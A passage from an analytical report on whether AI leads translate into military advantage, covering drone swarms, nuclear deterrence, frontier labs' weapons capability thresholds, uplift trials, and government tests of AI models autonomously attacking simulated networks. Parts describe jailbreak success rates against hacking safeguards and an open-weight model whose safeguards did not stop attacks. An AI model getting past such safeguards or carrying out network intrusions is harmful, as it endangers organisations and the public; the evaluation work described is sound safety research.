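In their example, one side has 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as effective as an enemy drone, which gives it a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The other side has 950 simpler drones with a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The drones may also be cheaper. The researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

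Numbers count so heavily in this model because every aircraft can attack at the same time. If the same 950 drones arrived in ten separate waves of 95, the jets in the model would destroy them all and lose only about 17 jets. The advantage therefore depends on coordination, and the weakest step is keeping hundreds of drones working together while the enemy jams their radios and shoots at them. Better AI on board would help because each drone would need less contact with the others and with its commanders.

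This route less clearly favors the country with the best AI. Under the square law, doubling the number of drones adds as much strength as making each one four times as effective. A government whose models are six months old but good enough to coordinate a swarm might therefore beat a rival with newer models and fewer factories.

### Finding submarines and missile launchers

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which means that enough of a country's weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back with terrible effect. To protect their weapons, nuclear powers hide some of them in submarines, and Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks. If an attacker could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike, it would not have to fear retaliation.

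In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence, discussed the problem of finding missile launchers carried on trucks. AI is good at this kind of task. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and it has plenty of images of Chinese launchers from parades in Beijing. A model trained on this material could greatly reduce the area an attacker must search and bomb.

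Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar almost completely, the ocean is noisy and getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes searching from space. Radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's surface wake in some conditions, and lasers can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, which they cannot yet do reliably without human control.

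The owner of the weapons can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or playing recordings of submarines underwater. But the attacker must destroy almost all of the weapons, since a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers and 10 submarines, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be only 33 percent.

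Missile defences could make up for a few misses, but at present they cost too much. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, where an attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender spends to stop them. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country leading in AI, by automating design, testing and paperwork. The evidence comes partly from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales.

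These figures don't quite support a tenfold reduction. If AI made all of that work free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their costs, so their rockets would be only two or three times cheaper. The rest would have to come from production, which includes welding and materials as well as office work. Pimpale points out that research and testing also account for much of the price of components. For example, an instrument that helps a satellite find its bearings can sell for more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But even a tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor in the example down to the price of the missile. Pimpale's example of a successful defence uses interceptors that cost $100,000, a price that would take a hundredfold reduction.

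An attacker could also try to cut the communications between a rival's leaders and its nuclear forces. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, and the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 parts, many of which back each other up. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union had a system designed to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

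Nobody can test all these methods together in advance, so a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on a system that had never done the job before.

### Faster weapons research

Generous, Cook and Pruet work at Los Alamos, the US government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), they argue that AI makes it affordable to try huge numbers of unlikely ideas. They imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, a problem on which some encryption depends. A very efficient team might have one promising idea a year, at a cost of more than a million dollars. AI agents can produce and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, or perhaps 30 cents each. Even if each of the agents' ideas were a million times less likely to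 work, they would still cost less per success than the mathematicians.

This arithmetic holds only if the thousandth idea differs usefully from the first and answers are easy to check. As examples, Generous and colleagues mention codebreaking, the design of explosive charges and methods of identifying undersea vehicles, the last of which could help find submarines. A new missile is harder to check because it needs flight tests before anyone can rely on it.

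For most weapons, building and testing are the weakest steps in turning an AI lead into a military advantage. Even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. But a government could almost immediately use a discovery that consists only of information, such as a way to break a code. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warned that a country that made one would keep it secret. AI has since made rapid progress in mathematics, where answers are often easy to check, so a breakthrough in codebreaking has become easier to imagine than one in missiles.

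### The claim that a lead could be decisive

Some writers believe that these routes together could end the contest between states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes their reasoning. AI first becomes able to do AI research, so the leading country improves its models faster than anyone else and its lead grows. It then uses those models to invent new weapons and produce them in large numbers. Eventually it can disable its rivals' defences quickly and with little loss to itself. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. The argument assumes that the country can keep control of its own AI, which many researchers doubt.

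*The Free World Must Prevail* makes the most forceful case that a lead in superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could become a military advantage. It is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He compares the effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

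Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would amount to 20 or 30 years in weapons. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of even a few months might be decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, with better sensors, huge numbers of tiny drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues also think superintelligence could give one state a strategic monopoly, though they present specific weapons only as possibilities. They add that rivals who feared this might sabotage the leader's data centres first.

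The Gulf War shows what superior weapons can do, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained people to use them, so the comparison to an AI lead holds only if weapons production and military training speed up along with research. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would still have got through.

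Anthropic's 2026 argument is more modest and concerns a nearer future. The company claims that when a model gets better at targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can use the new ability in "weeks, not years". It also expects AI to speed up research on computer chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI would bring a lead in other technologies important for security. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which would also benefit its own business. But it doesn't expect either side to win for good. If Anthropic is right, a lead could matter a great deal in a particular crisis without ever becoming decisive.

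### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even an enormous AI lead would let one nuclear power dictate to another. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States cannot force Russia or North Korea to give way on matters they consider vital, because both can threaten to use nuclear weapons. As long as that threat is credible, the outcome of a dispute depends more on which side is more willing to risk nuclear war than on which is stronger.

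Strategists disagree about how far AI would have to weaken a rival's threat of retaliation to give a country an advantage. Suppose an attacker could destroy 295 of a rival's 300 missiles. Most academic strategists would see little value in this ability, since the remaining five missiles could still devastate several cities. Others, whose view has long influenced American policy, think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They argue that being able to limit the damage makes a country's threats more believable, so AI could bring some advantage in a crisis well before it enabled a splendid first strike, which would leave the rival unable to retaliate.

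The greatest uncertainty is whether one country could turn progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rival could adapt, which Winter-Levy argues would create a dangerous period. Something similar may have happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and the US Navy became good at tracking them. But the US Navy was never able to destroy all of them at once.

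Countries may not be able to adapt quickly. Generous and colleagues note that the United States began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish the first in 2031. They doubt that programmes this slow could keep up with threats that AI discovers, and suggest preparing many different kinds of weapon for retaliation, though this could cause an arms race. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more optimistic because many countermeasures, such as dummy launchers, are simple enough for a country with outdated AI to build.

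It also matters how much warning a rival would get. A rival could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors years before they were ready, but might get no warning of a model that found launchers in images a government already had. Rapid progress in 2026 has therefore weakened the case for deterrence mainly where software alone could provide the advantage. It has done much less to overcome the limits seawater places on detection or to shorten the time needed to build a missile defence system. Pimpale, who thinks deterrence could fail, does not expect the necessary fall in costs until the 2030s.

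Even if deterrence survived, it could become more dangerous. A government that feared for its launchers might drive them faster, allow junior officers to order a launch, or fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Each of these would make an accident more likely, and the government might do them even if its rival didn't have the capability it feared. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that countries take when they bring AI into nuclear systems.

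### How quickly armed forces can adopt AI

A new technology seldom changes warfare until armed forces reorganise around it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four components of a military revolution: new technology, new military systems, new ways of fighting and changes in organisation. A better AI model supplies only the first. The RAND researchers consider organisational change at least as hard as the technical work, according to ScienceBlog. To benefit from cheap drones, for example, American commanders would have to accept losing many of them, and officials would have to stop adding expensive features.

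The country that develops the best models may not be the first to use them in its armed forces. Generous and colleagues argued in 2025 that American defence organisations could hardly use the most powerful models for many important purposes, because they lacked suitable computers and bought technology too slowly. They believed that China's companies and armed forces worked together more closely. If one country's models are six months ahead but its army takes a year longer than its rival's to adopt each new one, its soldiers will be using models six months behind their rival's. Anthropic partly agrees, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

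Whether an AI lead could become a military advantage within "weeks" depends on what has to change. A hacking unit that already has targets, staff and computers can use a better model almost as soon as it gets access. An air force might improve the coordination of its existing drones with a software update, although commanders would want to test it before relying on it in battle. Tracking submarines from space would require satellites that nobody has launched. The argument that militaries adopt technology slowly is therefore still strong for new hardware and for anything involving nuclear weapons, but weak for hacking.

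Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for the related view that AI will replace much human work without overturning the balance between states. Its supporters generally expect AI to make existing tasks faster and cheaper, but not to produce a weapon that lets one country prevail over all the others. Some also expect AI to progress slowly, though the events of 2026 have made that harder to defend. Their doubts about a decisive weapon don't depend on slow progress, because a government could have extremely capable models and still need years to build what those models design.

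### What defenders gain

Defenders can use AI too, and they may have the most to gain in hacking, where an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to protect everything. The RAND researchers think AI could reduce this disadvantage by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws. There is some evidence that it can also help repair old software. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

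Withers gives several reasons why attackers might still have the advantage. The best models may be expensive to run, which favours whoever can concentrate on a few targets. A ministry that spends $1 million checking 1,000 systems has $1,000 for each, while an attacker with $100,000 can spend it all on one. Complex software may also contain so many flaws that defenders can never fix them all. Defenders also suffer more from AI's mistakes, because an attacker whose program fails can often try again, while a faulty automatic repair can shut down the organisation it was meant to protect.

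Publishing a software fix can help attackers, because they can study it to find the flaw and then attack computers that haven't installed it yet. Finding the flaw this way used to take days or weeks, and AI could make it faster. Firefox can update itself on most people's computers, but a power company may have to wait months before it can safely switch off a control system to install a fix. So although defenders have made real gains in 2026, those gains are likely to help least with control systems like these, which an invading army would most want to attack.

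Which side gets a model first also matters. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, the kind of head start for defenders that Pilz and colleagues recommend. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had developed such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Withers thinks that decisions about how to develop and release AI can change the balance between attack and defence.

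Outside hacking, AI could help defenders hide. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, suggests that it could act as a "fog of war machine". Such a system might direct hundreds of decoys, send false radio messages and move real launchers only when no satellite was overhead. The RAND report gives a mathematical reason to think this would work, because combining information from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, and no known method solves every large case of such problems quickly. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

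The mathematics is less reassuring than it sounds because it concerns the hardest cases. An attacker may often manage with an approximate answer, which might be good enough for an army trying to destroy most of an enemy's tanks. It is of little use for a splendid first strike, which must destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, because a single convincing decoy could draw fire away from a real missile. A simpler reason for reassurance is that no AI system, however capable, can analyse information that its sensors never collected.

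## Controlled tests of weapons and hacking capability

Several AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Most thresholds cover help to novices or small groups. In 2025 Anthropic also adopted one for help to governments' weapons programmes, but by July 2026 it had replaced this with one that doesn't mention governments.

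### From state programmes to scarce specialists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model would reach CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. It would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially improve the work of "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. Anthropic's examples of such improvement were designing new weapons, speeding up existing work and greatly reducing technical barriers.

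Anthropic worried about novices because there are so many of them. A model past CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and the company saw no clear reason to expect defences to keep up. It required safeguards against misuse and theft by non-state attackers. It expected to need stronger safeguards for CBRN-4 but had not yet specified them.

Anthropic (2026) dates the state threshold to March 2025 in its log of changes to the policy. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised its threshold for new kinds of weapon in May. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, a model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The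 team must otherwise have needed such a specialist, and the weapon must be capable of causing a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The policy compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do if the best AI models dated from 2023.

This is easier to test than CBRN-4, because a company can compare a model's work with a specialist's but cannot observe how much a model speeds up a state programme. Fixing the baseline at 2023 also helps, because otherwise a dangerous model might look harmless only because open-weight models had become nearly as good.

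But the new definition fits a small programme better than a large one. Aum Shinrikyo had more than enough money to qualify, and a country with a few good microbiologists might lack only the specialist. A government that already employs several of the world's leading specialists has less need for a substitute. It could still gain a great deal from working faster, which counted towards CBRN-4 but not towards the new threshold.

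Anthropic covers some of this with another threshold, for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields including weapons development. It recommends that any developer whose models reach this threshold be able to make a strong case that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use them to become much more dangerous. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, where it finds progress easier to assess. A model could therefore become very useful to a government's weapons laboratory without any of these tests measuring that usefulness directly.

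Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind set a separate capability level for state programmes in the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It has "Critical" capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people. Government scientists would count as experts under the Critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) concerns help to actors with low to medium resources.

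For hacking, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level by what a model can do, without mentioning an attacker. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model would reach this level. Leaving out the attacker makes some sense, because if a model needs no skilled user, a novice and a state differ mainly in whether they can get the model, where they aim it and how many copies they run.

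### Trials with novices and experts

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give people the same task, let some of them use AI, and compare the results. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), describes an early trial of this kind. Small teams planned fictional attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

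OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain may have been chance, though it fits the argument that people who already know a subject can make more use of advice about it.

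Both trials used models that are now far out of date, and results on written plans looked different by May 2025. In a small trial reported by Anthropic, participants using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 63 percent on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, while those with only the internet scored 25 percent. Anthropic could no longer rule out CBRN-3 and applied its stronger safeguards. The next month, OpenAI described similar preparations as its models approached the High level for biology.

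It has been harder to show that AI helps people with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

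This is roughly what we would expect if tacit knowledge matters as much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks. A model can improve a plan directly, but a novice in a laboratory still has to notice that a culture looks wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice.

Righetti estimated the effects of an imagined AI coach, based on a strongly positive trial in which an extra 10 percent of science graduates make an influenza virus and an expert panel judges that AI has helped produce satisfactory attack plans. The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from an estimated 89,000 to 981,000. Expected deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, though the reviewers' middle estimate was only 8,000. These are averages over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no such epidemic.

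The novices in 2025 fell far short of an extra 10 percent. A repeat with models from December 2026 might turn out differently, because users would need less skill if the model could watch a video of their work and correct mistakes. The result matters less for a government either way, because its staff already know how to handle a culture.

### Why no trial reproduces a state programme

To measure how much AI helps a state weapons programme, researchers would have to compare whole programmes with and without it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons programmes, and governments that run them anyway keep them secret. The effect might also take years to appear. The Soviet virologists needed about five years to acquire weapons-specific skills, so an eight-week trial would have recorded no success with or without AI.

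Researchers could give expert teams a harmless project of similar difficulty, but they would need many teams. If AI raised the share of teams that completed the project from 40 to 60 percent, an experiment would need about 97 teams with AI and 97 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. With five scientists per team, it would occupy 970 scientists for the length of the project. If each team without AI also needed a world-leading specialist, the experiment would occupy 97 of the few hundred in the world.

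Developers rely heavily on expert judgement. They ask specialists to work through difficult problems with a model and say whether it contributed anything that would otherwise have required a colleague with rare expertise. Specialists can recognise good ideas that a novice would overlook and catch mistakes that a novice would believe. But these exercises often lack a comparison group, and specialists who find a design promising on paper have not seen it work. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong overall argument instead.

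Assessors may overrate fluent advice that would fail in the laboratory. They may also underrate what a government could do, because its scientists would have months to learn how to use the model, could train an open-weight or stolen model on the secret records of an earlier programme, and could test its suggestions until one worked.

### Tests on simulated networks

Hacking is much easier to test than weapons, because researchers can build a computer network and attack it legally. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes uplift, where AI helps a human attacker, from autonomy, where AI carries out the attack itself. The researchers gave models short hacking puzzles as a proxy for uplift, and complete attacks to measure autonomy. The models worked alone in both tests. Up to January 2026, models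 solved many of the easier puzzles but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from errors.

Newer models have overcome much of this weakness. The best evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks on which people or models practise attacks. Britain's AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI now estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

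*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the operator. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the NCSC reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at such an attack cost about £65, though no public model had yet finished one.

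The first complete success came in April, when Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, getting stuck on the ordinary computers before it reached the industrial control systems. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model completed both ranges. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much better protected network called Zero Energy.

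| Test reported (2026) | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
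| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The earlier ranges were easy targets because the models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The Last Ones also had a route through it by design. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

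AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of every eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so AISI's tasks were too short to measure the limit of its ability.

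The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones three months after Mythos Preview first did. It succeeded in one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government centre CAISI, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

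An attacker could partly make up for a low success rate by trying more often. If attempts were independent, ten of them at a 10 percent success rate would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. The better model's higher success rate would then matter more than it does in the test.

Kimi K3 was further behind in writing exploits, the programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the same benchmark, according to OpenAI. An individual attacking a neglected small business might not notice the difference between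 these models, but a government trying to break into well-maintained computers would.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its security. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain an administrator's password data for the research area.

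AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the models had to do their own security research, because nobody had planted a route for them to find. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, one of which took about five hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs are a small sample, but they suggest that GPT-6.2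 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 75 percent.

The range was still easier than it should have been. A mistake in the setup let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Zorz also reports that AISI had switched off some Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked updates released in September 2026 or later. No person or AI responded to alarms, and the network had none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

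Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's result. Zero Energy was hardened compared with earlier ranges, but a military network with every protection switched on and staff watching it would be a harder target. Irregular's finding leaves some doubt about how well the models would do against the targets that intelligence agencies care about most.

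The NCSC took the result seriously enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day. That seems right despite the qualifications, given how fast the models had improved since March.

### Who gains from cheap attacks

At $168 per run, computing costs no longer give governments much of an advantage over individuals. A person with $5,000 could pay for 29 runs. A government with $50 million could pay for almost 300,000, but many attackers want to get into only one network, and the scale argument is now much weaker for attacks like that.

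Safeguards remain a larger obstacle for individuals than for governments. AISI switched them off for its tests, which an ordinary customer cannot do. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to get help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, ten requests would give a 59 percent chance of at least one answer. But an attack needs many answers in a row, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky.

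A government that runs its own model or a stolen copy does not face the safeguards that customers do, so tests without safeguards describe its position better than a customer's. But it still needs a capable enough model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy every time, so a state with only models of that standard would have gained nothing on this test by running more of them.

Skilled staff may be able to get more out of a weaker model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test in which the American contractor Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. Then a cheap harness, meaning software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, closed the gap. This suggests that part of the apparent difference between models came from the software around them, which a competent hacking unit could write for itself, so a state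 may not need the very best model. Others could copy a cheap harness too, so states might not keep that advantage for long.

Nobody has measured how much these models would help a professional hacker. AISI's ranges test a model working alone. Zorz notes that AISI did not study how much a model would help a human attacker on Zero Energy, although AISI thought human guidance could improve the results. RAND's 2026 trial compared people with and without AI, but none of its participants were comparable to a government's best hackers. An expert who steps in when a model gets stuck might make rare successes common. Or the model might already do so well that an expert would add little, in which case AI would help states mainly by freeing their experts for harder targets.

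Some sceptics doubt that high benchmark scores mean much outside the laboratory. Epoch AI, a research group, describes one of their arguments in its review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is fair evidence against predictions that public access would cause immediate chaos. It is weaker evidence about states, because successful spying does not cause a visible catastrophe.

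### Stealth, persistence and choice of target

An intelligence agency usually wants to enter a network unnoticed. The tests are least informative about this ability, and the models' results are least impressive here. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the NCSC found the models of early 2026 noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular tested evasion separately and found almost no improvement between two generations. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52 percent, while the average on tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 percent.

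Even a moderate chance of detection adds up over a long attack. An attacker with a 52 percent chance of passing each of three independent checks would pass all three only 14 percent of the time. A criminal who needs an hour to steal some files may not care about being discovered afterwards. For a state that has spent years preparing to enter a defence ministry, discovery could end the operation and reveal its use of the same methods elsewhere. A model that breaks in reliably but is easily detected is therefore more useful to the criminal than to the state.

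But most of these tests gave the models no reason to hide their activity, so the results don't measure how well a model would do if told to move slowly and avoid attention. A state could also train a model for stealth, using its own records of which methods defenders had noticed.

Persistence means keeping access after the first break-in, often for months or years. A run on Zero Energy ended when the model obtained the password data, typically within a day or two. To stay hidden for a year, an attacker has to keep access through software updates, password changes and new equipment, and sometimes do nothing for long periods. To measure this ability, a test would have to run for a similar time or simulate the passage of that time. Without such a test, the cyber ranges give little evidence for or against the claim in the previous section that AI could keep access to ten systems ready for the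 morning of an invasion.

In every range, the designers also chose the target and the goal. A state has to decide which of thousands of networks is worth entering, which documents matter, and whether a successful attack might start a war. AI might help with these decisions by reading large amounts of stolen material, but the ranges do not test whether it can. Governments already employ analysts to make these decisions, so a model that can only break into networks is more useful to them than to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

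### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography avoids some of these difficulties because a test can produce exactly what an attacker wants. If a model finds a mathematical weakness in a code, experts can check it on paper, and the weakness affects everyone who uses the code.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes a code about 18 quintillion times easier to break.

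HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*. An attack on it would have let someone forge signatures, for example to make a malicious software update look genuine. It would not have let them read private messages, which requires a weakness in the encryption protecting those messages.

A state would gain far more than an individual from a weakness of that kind. Intelligence agencies can intercept encrypted messages in bulk and store them in the hope of reading them later. An agency that had recorded an embassy's traffic for ten years and then found a way to break the encryption could read the whole archive at once. A criminal who found the same weakness would probably have no such archive, and could read only messages they intercepted from then on.

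The discovery is even more valuable if the agency keeps it secret, because it can then keep reading new messages and act on the old ones without the embassy suspecting. If the agency's government announced the weakness, the embassy would change its encryption, warn its informants and revise any plans it had discussed. An announcement would also help every other government that had recorded messages protected by the same encryption.

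How long the secret lasts depends partly on who has the best models. If a frontier model takes 60 hours to find a weakness, another government with a similar model may find it soon afterwards, or a researcher may find and publish it. A government whose models are six months ahead might be the only one to know about the weakness for those six months. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before a code comes into use, as happened with HAWK. But they cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded, because changing the encryption doesn't change the stored copies.

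## Recorded misuse of AI by state-linked hackers

Threat reports show what hackers have done with AI outside cyber ranges, where researchers choose the target and switch off the model's safeguards. AI developers publish some of these reports after closing accounts that broke their rules, and security companies publish others after investigating break-ins.

The earliest reports described hackers using AI for fairly ordinary work. In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Russian group, Forest Blizzard, is a military intelligence unit. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) summarises Microsoft's finding that the group used language models to research satellite communications and radar imaging, and to help write routine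 scripts. A search engine and a competent programmer could have given the group much the same help.

### GTG-1002

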